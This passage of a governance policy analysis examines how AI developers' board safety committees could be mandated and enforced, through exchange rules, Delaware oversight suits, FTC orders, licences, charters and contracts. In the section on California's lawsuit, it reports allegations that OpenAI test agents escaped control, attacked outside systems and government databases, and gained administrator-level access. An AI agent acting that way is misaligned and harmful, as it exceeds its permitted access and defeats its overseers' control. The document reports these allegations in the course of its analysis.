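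Anthropic's structure is the most complicated. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of common stock, only one for sale. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, which leaves the other three to the founders' company, Founder LLC. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders control Founder LLC, because each has one vote. The share counts in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* suggest that the founders together own only about 13% of the company.

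Alphabet is a borderline case. Neither Page nor Brin alone holds a majority of the votes, and Nasdaq treats several holders as one controlling group only if they have publicly filed a notice that they are acting together.

### Why exchange rules stop at the exchange

An exchange has power over a company only because the company wants its shares to trade there, so the threat of delisting has no effect on Northmoor. The SEC could not use Rule 10A-3 against Northmoor either, because the rule applies to exchanges rather than directly to companies.

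Some companies report to the SEC without being listed. A company must start reporting if it sells bonds or shares in a registered public offering, or once it has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares with 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who do not meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise. People who received their shares as pay in exempt offerings don't count, so a developer can have thousands of employee shareholders and stay below the limit. If Northmoor crossed the limit, it would have to disclose which directors it considered independent and report a director's resignation within four business days, but it would not have to have any independent directors.

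Delisting is also a weak sanction against a controlling shareholder. If Meta were delisted, its small shareholders would lose the market where they sell their shares, but Zuckerberg would keep his 56.1% of the votes.

A newly listed company gets time to comply even with the audit committee rules. Under Rule 10A-3, the committee needs one independent member when the company's registration takes effect, an independent majority within 90 days and only independent members within a year. For Anthropic, the later deadlines fall in mid-February and mid-November 2027. The extra time is reasonable for audit committees, because a start-up's board often consists largely of founders and investors. A safety committee should not get it, because a developer may have released dangerous models for years before it lists, and it has months to prepare for the listing.

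Controlled companies are permanently exempt from both exchanges' requirements for a majority of independent directors, an independent pay committee and an independent nominating committee. The reasoning is that someone who holds most of the votes should be free to choose the board. SpaceX has claimed controlled status, so it did not need an independent pay committee to approve Musk's pay, according to National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026). Part of that pay replaces an award from xAI and depends on SpaceX's market value and on building enormous data centres in space. Musk therefore has a personal reason to want the AI business to expand quickly.

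The exemptions do not extend to the audit committee. Once any phase-in has ended, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic must each have one whose members are independent. Congress decided that outside shareholders need accurate accounts whoever controls the company. The case for treating safety committees the same way is stronger, because most of the people at risk from a dangerous model own no shares. Exchanges could adopt such a standard with the SEC's approval. It would now cover five of the six signatories, up from three at the start of the year, but neither OpenAI nor Northmoor.

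### How a controlling holder can comply and still win

Suppose Northmoor adopted the audit committee rules for its safety committee and found three members who passed every independence test. The founder could still remove one of them and elect an equally independent replacement the same day, leaving the committee one member short for only a few hours. The new member might be honest and well qualified, but she would know why the founder had removed her predecessor.

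He may never need to do this. If members expect that he would, they may save their objections for the worst cases. He also has milder options, such as declining to renominate a member or having the board narrow the committee's powers.

A controlling shareholder can sometimes obstruct a board committee's plan and remove directors who support it, even at a listed company. In 2019 a committee of directors at Sears Hometown, a retailer listed on Nasdaq, planned to liquidate one of the company's two main businesses. Its majority shareholder, Eddie Lampert, thought this would destroy value. Acting by written consent, he changed the bylaws to obstruct the plan and removed two of the directors he thought most determined to carry it out. In 2024 a Delaware judge held that a controlling shareholder who uses his votes in this way must not harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence. The judge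 found that Lampert had not broken this duty when he intervened, because he had acted in good faith and for a legitimate reason.

Northmoor's founder could probably give a similar explanation. If he sincerely believed that the committee was exaggerating the evaluator's finding and that the company would lose its lead if it delayed, a court might well accept that he meant to protect the company. A rule meant to stop him would have to restrict the removal itself, for example by requiring cause or an outside body's consent.

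At SpaceX, no other shareholder has enough votes to restrain Musk, who is chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* describes him as nearly impossible to fire. At Anthropic, power is divided between the Trust, which can remove the directors it elects, including both members of the safety and risk committee, and the founders, who control the other seats.

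The Trust's support would protect the committee less if, as Mowshowitz concluded, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class E stock, which is for employees other than the founders and carries votes only on certain limited matters. The filing also provides for a future without the Trust's special shares. According to Reuters, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions if those shares passed to someone who did not share the company's mission. Those provisions would govern what directors consider, but the new holder could still choose the directors.

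### What the oversight duty requires

Directors can face a lawsuit for ignoring a safety risk whether or not their company is listed. Under Delaware law, they must try in good faith to have a system that reports the company's central risks to the board, and they must respond to the warnings it produces. This duty comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case, in which the judge called a claim for breaching it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win. A shareholder can argue that the directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored it. Either way, the shareholder must show bad faith, not just carelessness.

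For two decades courts dismissed most of these claims early. *Marchand v. Barnhill*, decided by Delaware's Supreme Court in 2019, showed that some could go ahead. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and in 2015 a listeria outbreak linked to its products killed three people. Inspectors and the company's own tests had found problems at its plants for years. But the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report such problems. Its minutes contained no sign that directors had heard about the warnings. The court held that these facts, if true, supported a claim of bad faith, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company with one kind of product. The case later settled for $60 million.

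A shareholder in Blue Bell, a private company long dominated by one family, brought the suit that revived the oversight duty.

In its 2021 Boeing ruling, the Delaware Court of Chancery applied *Marchand* to a much larger company. Two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The court found that the shareholders had a plausible case against the directors. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not discuss it regularly, and internal safety complaints had no established route to directors. After the first crash, the board treated it largely as a public relations problem. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle, and the company promised governance changes, but serious safety problems followed.

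In both cases, the court decided only that the claims were strong enough to proceed. Neither case went to trial on whether the directors had broken their duty, and a court could have found for them after hearing all the evidence.

Like Blue Bell, a frontier developer depends on one kind of product with a well-known danger. If it had no board safety committee and no other way for warnings to reach directors, a shareholder could rely on *Marchand* almost point by point. Boards therefore have good reason to create a committee and keep records of its meetings.

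Directors are harder to sue for poor oversight once a committee exists. In 2022 the Court of Chancery ruled on a case against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity, but neither had reported to the full board on the subject for roughly two years. The judge thought this was poor oversight but dismissed the case because the committees were not a sham, the company had broken no law on cybersecurity, and nothing suggested bad faith. A developer with an understaffed safety committee that rarely reports to the board could therefore be safer from lawsuits than a developer with no committee, even if neither developer does much to make its models safer.

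### Who can sue, and who can see the records?

An oversight claim belongs to the company, because the directors have harmed the company. A shareholder who brings it on the company's behalf normally has to show that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue, and the claim must concern events that happened while the shareholder owned shares. Someone worried about a listed developer can buy a share to be able to challenge what its directors do afterwards, but an outsider can't readily do this at Northmoor, because its shares aren't publicly traded.

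Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can also bring a claim that the directors failed to balance profit against the company's stated public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Delaware limits this claim to shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

| Type of Delaware company | Who can sue over failed oversight | Who can sue over the PBC's balancing duty | Who can inspect records |
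|---|---|---|---|
| Listed, not a PBC | Any shareholder at the time of the failure | Not applicable | Any shareholder with a proper purpose |
| Venture-backed, not a PBC | Same, but the shareholders are mostly founders, funds and staff | Not applicable | Same, though staff may have signed away the right and funds often negotiate fuller access |
| Unlisted PBC | Same as for other venture-backed companies | Holders of at least 2% | Same as for other venture-backed companies |
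| Listed PBC | Any shareholder at the time of the failure | Holders of at least 2% or $2 million in shares, whichever is less | Any shareholder with a proper purpose |

Listing makes the balancing claim far easier to bring because it lowers the stake shareholders need. At its offering price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, so the 2% stake required of an unlisted company's shareholders would have cost about $22 billion. Now that it is listed, the threshold is $2 million, or about 24,100 shares, which many pension funds and some individual employees could afford.

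The holders who could meet the higher threshold alone are often the least likely to complain that a developer is moving too fast. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each owned more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offering price. Both also sell it computing power. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and its suppliers benefit if it grows quickly.

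Even an eligible shareholder would struggle to win the balancing claim. Directors satisfy the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict unless it would in an ordinary company, so Northmoor's fund partner would still count as disinterested. People whom a model might harm cannot bring the claim unless they also own enough shares.

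Whether shareholders can bring a case often depends on their access to records. In both *Marchand* and the Boeing case, shareholders used Delaware's inspection law to get board documents before suing. The legislature narrowed that law in 2025. A shareholder with a proper purpose can now generally see the minutes of board and committee meetings, the materials directors received for decisions they took, and the questionnaires used to judge directors' independence. Emails between managers are usually out of reach. The shareholder could therefore see a safety committee's minutes, and also an evaluator's report if the committee received it in connection with a decision. If managers never sent the committee the report, the shareholder might learn only that the minutes do not mention it, although a similar omission helped the shareholders in *Marchand*.

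Suppose Northmoor released its model on 8 March with the gap in its monitoring, and a serious incident followed. An engineer who owned shares could ask for the committee's minutes, unless she had waived that right when she joined. Unexercised options would not count as shares. To sue, she would have to show that at least half the board could not judge her claim fairly.

With one seat empty, the board has six directors, so the engineer would need three. The founder is one, and the finance chief, who works for him, is probably another. For the third, she would need one of the fund partners or outsiders, perhaps by showing that they had knowingly ignored the evaluator's finding. If Northmoor filled the empty seat before she sued, she would need four of seven. Appointing a well-qualified outsider would improve the committee and also make it harder for her to sue over what it had missed.

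SpaceX shows how far a company can limit shareholder lawsuits. It is a Texas company, so Delaware's decisions on oversight do not bind the courts that would hear a dispute. Mint reports that shareholders must together hold 3% of the stock to sue on the company's behalf, and that an arbitration requirement prevents class actions. At SpaceX's offering price, which valued the company at about $1.77 trillion, 3% was about $53 billion. By contrast, a man with nine Tesla shares was able to sue in Delaware and win a ruling against Musk's pay, though an appeal later restored the pay.

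Those limits may not survive a court challenge. *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* (Jarvis, 2026) calls the arrangement untested and reports that lawyers expect it to be challenged in court. The lawyers also warn that SpaceX might face an unmanageable number of separate arbitrations. Until a court rules, a shareholder who thinks SpaceX's directors are neglecting xAI's safety has few practical options.

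### Does fiduciary duty give the Accord legal teeth?

Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, claimed in October 2026 that it does. The Accord has no penalties of its own, but courts can enforce the legal duty that directors already owe their companies.

Directors have a duty of oversight whether or not their company is listed, as the case against Blue Bell's directors showed. The Accord could make a claim that they breached this duty easier to prove. If an evaluator warns the committee about a serious fault and the minutes show that nobody followed it up, a shareholder has evidence that the directors knew. Lawyers will tell directors this, and many directors will be more careful even if nobody sues them.

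However, breaking the Accord is not in itself a breach of fiduciary duty. Directors may change a voluntary policy if they honestly think the company would be better off. When oversight claims succeed, it is usually because the company broke a law that directors had made no effort to follow, or because directors consciously disregarded a central legal risk. SolarWinds' directors avoided liability partly because no such law applied. A claim would be stronger if the developer had also broken its own published framework, because that can be illegal in California. The claim's legal force would then come mainly from the state's statute, and the Accord would be additional evidence.

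The duty also protects the company rather than the public. If a model helps someone attack a hospital but the developer loses no customers and pays no compensation, shareholders may have little loss to recover, and any money would go to the company, not the hospital. A reckless release that causes no incident would probably bring in revenue, and nobody would have damages to claim.

Shareholder lawsuits can also come too late. Shareholders sued Blue Bell and Boeing after people had died. A court can in principle order directors to stop before any harm occurs, but judges are reluctant to overrule a business decision. Northmoor's shareholders would also have had one week to find out about the vacancy, obtain the minutes and persuade a judge.

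The duty is as strict in a private company as in a listed one, but fewer people can enforce it. At Northmoor, those people are mainly the founder, two funds and employees with shares. The founder made the decision, so is unlikely to challenge it. The funds would gain from a release on schedule, and might sue only after an accident had reduced the value of their holdings. An employee could act earlier, but she would be suing the people who control her career and the price of shares she may be unable to sell.

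Kupor's claim is therefore most convincing for a listed company with no controlling shareholder, such as Nvidia. It is weaker at Northmoor and weaker still at SpaceX. Even at Nvidia, the duty would give directors a reason to have a functioning committee and pay attention to it, but would not set a minimum number of members or a deadline for filling a seat.

### What would happen to OpenAI's committee after a listing?

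If OpenAI went public, the listed company would presumably be its PBC. The exchange's rules would not apply to the SSC, which belongs to the nonprofit, and a share sale would not normally end the contract that gives the committee its approval right. The nonprofit appoints every PBC director through a special class of shares, Class N. Fortune (2026) describes both the appointment power and the committee's approval right as surviving the 2025 restructuring. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that both would also survive a listing.

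OpenAI might weaken the committee beforehand to attract investors, who may pay less for a company whose products another organisation can stop. It must notify California's Attorney General before any material change to the committee's authority, so it could not make such a change quietly. But a narrow reading of "safety and security" could limit the approval right even if the contract's wording stayed the same.

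A listing could make that wording public, because companies that sell shares to the public must file their material contracts with the SEC. An agreement that lets a nonprofit's committee halt the PBC's main products would probably count as material, though OpenAI could redact some terms. Outsiders might then be able to judge whether resuming the cyber evaluations in July 2026 required the SSC's consent.

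Other disclosure would be incomplete. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano do not sit on the PBC's board, so the rule on directors' departures would not require the PBC to report it if either left the SSC. OpenAI could also claim the exemptions for controlled companies as long as the nonprofit elected every director. The California Memorandum would still require an independent majority on the PBC's board and independent committees for pay and nominations, even if the exchange did not.

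New shareholders could sue the PBC's directors for failing to oversee its risks, but they could not easily sue Kolter or Christiano, who owe their duties to the nonprofit. The nonprofit is a large shareholder and could easily meet the ownership threshold for a claim over the balancing duty. But most of its directors also sit on the PBC's board, so those directors would have to decide whether to sue themselves.

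## How can the rules be enforced without a stock exchange?

Regulators already enforce committee rules on unlisted companies. A large mutual insurer, for example, belongs to its policyholders and has no shares to trade, but it must usually have an audit committee made up mainly of independent members. It complies because it needs a licence to sell insurance. Northmoor needs no licence to release a model, so enforcement has to rely on some other benefit the company wants or a penalty it wants to avoid.

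| Route | Legal hook | Committee rule | Sanction | Could it reach Northmoor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured banks | Deposit insurance | Independent audit committee, with stricter rules at larger banks | Orders, fines, removal of directors | Only if Congress created a similar permission for AI |
| Insurers | State licence | Share of independent members rises with premiums | Regulator's orders and, in the end, the licence | Only if a state licensed developers |
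| California electric utilities | Yearly safety certificate | Board safety committee with relevant experience | Loss of legal and financial protection | Yes, if a state offered developers a similar benefit |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders | Unfair or deceptive conduct | Written for each case; Facebook had to create a privacy committee | Penalties for breaking the order | Yes, after a violation |
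| Health-care integrity agreements | Settlement of fraud claims | Board or committee reviews compliance | Daily penalties, exclusion from federal health programmes | No, but a similar settlement could |
| Charity law | State supervision of a nonprofit | Whatever the nonprofit has agreed to | Court orders | No, because it has no nonprofit parent |
| State consumer and nuisance law | Deception or danger to the public | None, unless a promise or a court order creates one | Court orders, penalties | Yes |
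| Charter or contract | Consent | Whatever the parties agree | Court orders, damages, loss of the contract | Yes, if those in control agree |

### Conditions on an activity

A bank needs the approval of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to take insured deposits, so it cannot ignore the FDIC's rules on audit committees. Those rules, in Part 363 of the agency's regulations, apply to banks with at least $1 billion in assets, up from $500 million before 2026. Every committee member must be an outside director, which excludes the bank's officers and employees. At banks with $5 billion or more in assets, every member must also be independent of management, while a majority is enough at smaller ones.

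The largest banks must also keep "large customers" off the committee. A large customer is one whose departure would probably do material harm to the bank. This test considers the customer's importance to the bank, whereas the NYSE's test compares payments with the revenue of the director's own firm. The insurance customer that provides 6% of Northmoor's revenue might well count as a large customer, even though its chief executive passes the NYSE's test.

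Under the FDIC's rules, a regulator may also let a smaller bank have fewer independent members if the bank has had real difficulty recruiting competent outsiders. A bank that grows past a threshold generally has until the end of that financial year to rearrange its committee. If a bank refuses, regulators can order it to comply, fine it for each day of delay and remove directors. None of these sanctions requires the bank to have listed shares, and many American banks are unlisted.

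State insurance regulators require a larger share of an insurer's audit committee to be independent as its premiums rise. Their national association wrote a Model Audit Rule, which states adopt as law. An insurer with up to $300 million in yearly premiums needs no independent members on the committee. Above $300 million and up to $500 million, at least half must be independent, and above $500 million, at least three-quarters. At the top level, a committee of three must therefore be entirely independent, because two out of three is only 67%, but a committee of four can include one insider.

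If an insurer doesn't name an audit committee, the rule treats the whole board as the committee, so someone is always responsible for its duties. For members who lose their independence for reasons outside their control, the rule copies the cure clause in Rule 10A-3, except that the insurer notifies the state instead of an exchange. Smaller insurers can request a hardship waiver. The regulator can require a more independent committee at an insurer in financial trouble, whatever its size.

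That last power would suit AI developers better than the scale. Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, since a developer with few customers can train a very capable one, whereas premiums reasonably reflect how much harm an insurer's failure could do. A scale for developers could rise with computing power or tested capabilities instead, and a serious incident could move a company to the strictest level.

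California's rule for electric utilities is the closest existing match to a rule on safety committees for AI developers' boards. After wildfires started by power lines pushed PG&E, the state's largest utility, into bankruptcy, the legislature passed AB 1054 in 2019, which created a yearly safety certificate. To get one, a utility needs, among other things, an approved fire prevention plan, a pay scheme that rewards executives for safety, and a board safety committee "composed of members with relevant safety experience".

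A utility can operate without the certificate, but it takes on more financial risk if its equipment starts a fire. When a utility with a valid certificate asks to recover the cost of such a fire from customers, it is presumed to have acted reasonably unless someone raises serious doubt. The certificate also allows a limit on how much the utility must repay to a state wildfire fund. A utility that let its committee lapse could therefore lose billions of dollars after a large fire, even though the act sets no fine for an empty seat.

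The committee rule sets no minimum number of members, does not require them to be independent and does not define "relevant". A bigger worry about copying it is that a developer might create a committee on paper to gain protection from lawsuits, and then be less careful because of that protection. A state could reduce this risk by checking the committee on the day of each release. Northmoor would then have no protection for the model it released on 8 March, when its committee had only two members, and its lawyers would have had a strong reason to recommend delaying the release.

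### The Facebook order

An order against one company can be far more detailed than a general law, because the company has usually broken the law already and agrees to the terms in order to settle. In 2012 Facebook accepted an order from the FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, after the agency accused it of misleading users about privacy. The FTC later concluded that Facebook had broken that order. In 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 for a settlement in which the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order lasting 20 years.

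The new order required an independent privacy committee of the board, whose members could understand compliance programmes and privacy policies. An independent nominating committee had to choose them, so Mark Zuckerberg could not. According to the FTC's announcement, only a supermajority of the board could dismiss a member. Northmoor's outsiders have no such protection. Even with it, a member may not be re-elected at a company where one person has most of the votes.

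The order also required the committee to approve the company's privacy compliance officers, and only the committee could remove them. An outside assessor reported to the committee every quarter. Zuckerberg had to certify compliance to the FTC himself, and a false certification could expose him to civil and criminal penalties. Personal certification may be the easiest part of the order to copy for AI, because a chief executive who must sign a statement that the committee has all its members will probably ask whether it does.

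In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had broken the 2019 settlement's terms too. The outside assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme that the agency considered serious. The agency also alleged that the company had misled parents about whom their children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app, and had given some app developers more access to users' data than it had said. Meta called the move a political stunt and challenged the FTC's power to change the order.

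These allegations concerned the privacy programme and what the company had told users, not the committee's membership. Much of the conduct behind the claims about children and app developers also took place before the committee could have had much effect. The assessor's findings are harder to excuse, because a committee with carefully chosen members and its own sources of information was supposed to prevent such gaps. But without the order, the FTC would have had no assessor's report to act on.

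The FTC proposed barring Meta from launching new products or services until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme complied. A similar term for an AI developer could bar releases until an outsider confirmed that the safety committee was complete and had read the evaluator's report. The FTC could seek such a term from a private company as easily as from a listed one, but it would need a violation as grounds.

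### Daily penalties in health care

When a hospital chain or drug company settles claims that it defrauded public health programmes, the US health department's inspector general often asks it to sign a corporate integrity agreement, which usually lasts five years. In return, the government agrees not to exclude the company from Medicare and Medicaid. Few health-care companies could survive exclusion, so the inspector general can demand a lot. Many of the companies that sign have no listed shares.

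A typical agreement requires the board, or a committee that includes independent directors, to meet at least quarterly to review compliance. Once a year its members sign a resolution stating that they have made reasonable inquiries and that, to the best of their knowledge, the compliance programme is effective. If they cannot sign, they must explain why and describe what they are doing about it. Agreements commonly also require the company to report changes in board membership within a few weeks.

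The penalties come in two stages, each of which gives the company time to fix the breach. A company that fails to do something the agreement requires, such as keeping the board's oversight in place, typically owes $1,000 to $2,500 a day. After a demand letter, it has about ten days to fix the breach and pay, or to ask for a hearing. For a material breach, the inspector general can threaten exclusion, and the company then has 30 days to fix the breach. If it needs longer, it can avoid exclusion by showing that it has started the fix, is working diligently and has a timetable.

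If Northmoor left the seat empty for 90 days, a penalty of $2,500 a day would total $225,000, which is trivial for a company with $1 billion in revenue. But a small daily charge is useful because it starts without a trial and makes the finance department ask every month why the seat is empty. The threat of exclusion from Medicare is the main pressure to comply. AI developers have no equivalent of Medicare, though the federal government is becoming a large customer for some of them.

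This route can reach a tightly controlled private company, but it may achieve little there. For example, members of the Sackler family owned Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, when it signed a five-year integrity agreement in 2007. In 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty to federal crimes that prosecutors dated from 2007 to 2017.

### Charity law

Charity law applies to OpenAI through its nonprofit parent. State attorneys general supervise charitable assets for the public under common law and, in California, also under statute, as the San Francisco Foundation argued in a petition about OpenAI's restructuring. If the nonprofit's directors let the SSC stop functioning, an attorney general could argue that they were neglecting the nonprofit's mission and ask a court to make them restore the committee.

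The nonprofit alone appoints and removes the operating company's directors, as JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* notes. A court order requiring the nonprofit to take its oversight seriously could therefore indirectly influence who runs the business.

The offices of the two attorneys general also have regular opportunities to ask about the committee. The nonprofit's directors must check in with them twice a year, and senior people from the operating company must do so every quarter. The Delaware Department of Justice also secured advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. A vacancy on the SSC might not count as a significant change, but the loss of its chair probably should.

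Charity law depends heavily on the official in charge, because members of the public generally cannot sue to enforce a charity's purposes and can only ask the attorney general to act. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes a letter in which more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups urged California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to revisit his deal with OpenAI, a request he was free to refuse. Charity law would not help at Northmoor, because no charity owns any part of the company.

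### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI's nonprofit and operating company on 16 November 2026 under laws that apply to almost any business. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

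In the deception claim, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that it instead deliberately left out or removed safeguards that it puts on released models, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. The nuisance claim is that such testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. California argues that this possible harm outweighs the social value of unsafe tests.

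Besides the Hugging Face breach, the complaint alleges that agents attacked other outside systems, including government databases, and that a swarm of them gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these reports are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

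Neither of the two claims is for breach of the California Memorandum, and the complaint's opening paragraphs mention neither the Memorandum nor the SSC. Suing under general law makes practical sense because the Memorandum carries no penalty, and the state would need records of what the SSC knew to prove that OpenAI bypassed it. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), OpenAI allegedly handed over blog posts and outside communications, but these would not show what the SSC knew.

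The SSC's conduct could still become an issue in the lawsuit, because the state alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models "without proper oversight" and the SSC has the clearest duty to oversee them. California could request the SSC's minutes as evidence, which might show whether managers told it about the agents' message board.

A court order could also change how the committee works. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) describes a suit that would force OpenAI to build monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A judge might add a duty to report failures to the SSC, or the two sides might settle on committee terms like Facebook's. Both the nonprofit, which has the committee, and the operating company, which must obey the committee, are defendants, so one order could bind both. An order against the operating company alone might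 protect the committee's access to information but could not fill its seats.

The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. But California courts can count each misleading statement instead. In 2022 an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company more than the penalties.

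Other states have similar laws. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over the Hugging Face breach in August. Florida had already sued five OpenAI companies and Altman personally in June over harm to ChatGPT's users, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. These cases concern safety and deception rather than board structure, but an unlisted developer has no special defence against them.

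Like SB 53, these laws let a state enforce a company's promises about a committee but give the company no reason to make any. If Northmoor had never mentioned its committee to customers, the state would have to prove that the release or the testing was itself unfair or dangerous.

### Could the FTC enforce the Accord?

The Cato Institute has suggested applying the same idea at federal level, where the FTC could punish signatories of the Accord for broken promises. On 14 October 2026 the agency served two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, with demands for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

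To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company made a misleading statement that was likely to affect consumers' decisions. Someone who chooses a chatbot to write emails may not care how many directors reviewed it, though a hospital or bank buying a model for sensitive work might care more. The FTC could also argue that a company that publicly promised a committee but has none has misled people about its safety in general.

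Even if the FTC wins, it generally cannot collect civil penalties for a first act of deception under its main statute. It normally obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Those penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. Facebook's $5 billion payment came after such an order was already in place. In Northmoor's case, obtaining an order could take longer than finding a director for the empty seat.

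OpenAI poses an extra problem because the FTC's authority mostly covers businesses run for profit, and the SSC belongs to a nonprofit. The agency could probably require the operating company to obey the committee, but it might have to defend its authority to give orders to the nonprofit.

A developer that never signed the Accord has made no promise for the FTC to enforce. The Cato Institute asks whether officials would wait for a court ruling or settlement before punishing a company that did sign, and whether they might use export controls to keep its models off the market. A committee that makes unpopular decisions could then be vulnerable to the officials who are meant to protect it.

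### Charters and contracts

A company can also bind itself, most safely by putting the committee's rules in its charter. Directors cannot change the charter without a shareholder vote, but they can usually rewrite a resolution governing a committee at their next meeting. Northmoor's charter could require a safety committee of three, ban releases while a seat is empty and let an outside body choose the members. If the board ignored the ban, a shareholder could ask a Delaware court to stop the release.

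The founder's 60% of the votes would be enough to win the shareholder vote on an ordinary charter amendment. If changing a clause required two-thirds of the votes, he would need another 6.7 percentage points. Either fund on Northmoor's board could provide them if its votes match its shares, since one owns 12% and the other 8%. It would be safer to give an outside trust a special share and require its consent for any change, because the founder could not outvote the trust with help from people who also want early releases.

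The choice between charter and bylaws also matters for rules on removing directors. In *Frechter v. Zier* (2017), a Delaware judge struck down a bylaw that required two-thirds of the votes to remove a director, because the state's law lets a majority do it. The law gives charters more freedom to require larger votes, so a company that wanted to copy the protection in the Facebook order should not rely on its bylaws.

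Investors could demand similar terms before putting in money. Since 2024 Delaware's statute has expressly allowed a company to agree by contract with its shareholders not to take specified actions without someone's consent. A fund could insist that Northmoor release nothing while its committee was short of a member. But the fund could also waive the term whenever waiting became expensive. To prevent that, the contract could give an outside trust or the committee the right to enforce the term.

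Lenders may have a stronger interest in caution than shareholders do. A successful release can multiply the value of a fund's shares, but a lender normally gets back only its loan and interest. It therefore has less to gain from a gamble, and it still loses if an accident ruins the company. A lender that finances Northmoor's data centre could treat a committee seat left empty for more than 60 days as a breach of the loan. It would do so only if it believed the committee reduced the lender's own risk, and lenders have little evidence on that so far.

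Governments can enforce the rules through their purchasing contracts. A federal agency could require any developer that supplies it with models to certify each quarter that its safety committee had three independent members. If the company lied to get paid, it could owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act, and an employee who exposed the lie could sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. The Act applies only if the lie mattered to the government's decision to pay, so the contract should make the committee an express condition of payment.

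Defence contracting provides a close precedent. When a foreign owner controls an American contractor that handles classified work, the Pentagon can require an agreement that puts outside directors on the contractor's board. These directors need government approval and serve on the board's Government Security Committee alongside company officers with security clearances. The contractor is often an unlisted subsidiary with a single shareholder, which stock exchange rules do not cover. If it breaks the agreement, it can lose its clearance and therefore the classified work.

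Procurement conditions bind only companies that want the contract, and a government that buys models may want fewer restrictions on them. The Cato Institute cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as a sign that wide discretion over developers can be abused. Committee members approved by an agency that wants a model quickly would have a new conflict of interest, so a different agency should approve them.

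### Which state's rules apply?

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs relations among the company, its directors and its shareholders. Northmoor could have its offices and staff entirely in California and still follow Delaware law on who may sit on its committees. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), Delaware's Supreme Court refused to apply a California rule on shareholder voting to a Delaware company with strong ties to California.

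California tested this doctrine in 2018 with a law that set a minimum number of women directors at listed companies headquartered in the state, wherever they were incorporated. A state judge struck it down in 2022 because it treated people differently by sex, which left open whether California may set other rules for the boards of Delaware companies. A rule on safety directors would not treat people differently by sex, but it would still raise that question.

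OpenAI has already seen an argument of this kind. In a letter to California's Attorney General, OpenAI (2025) referred to a petition's claims about the "purported inapplicability of the internal affairs doctrine" and the choice between California and Delaware law. The word "purported" suggests that the company did not accept these claims. The dispute became less urgent because OpenAI later agreed to California's terms.

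A state is in a stronger position when it regulates what a company does than when it regulates the company's internal affairs. A law requiring every developer to have three independent directors would look like a rule about internal affairs. California could instead forbid the release of a model there unless three independent directors had approved it, although a court might still treat that as a rule about internal affairs. AB 1054 similarly ties its committee to a certificate. Insurance regulators mostly defer to the home state, and the Model Audit Rule's committee provisions do not apply to insurers from other states. If AI rules followed that model, much would depend on what Delaware required.

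Congress does not face this limit, and Rule 10A-3 is already a federal rule about boards. But Congress could also block state rules. *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Department of Justice, 2025) reports that 36 attorneys general opposed using a defence bill to override state laws on AI risk. The following month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and in late 2026 Congress was still arguing over how much state law the FRONTIER Act should replace.

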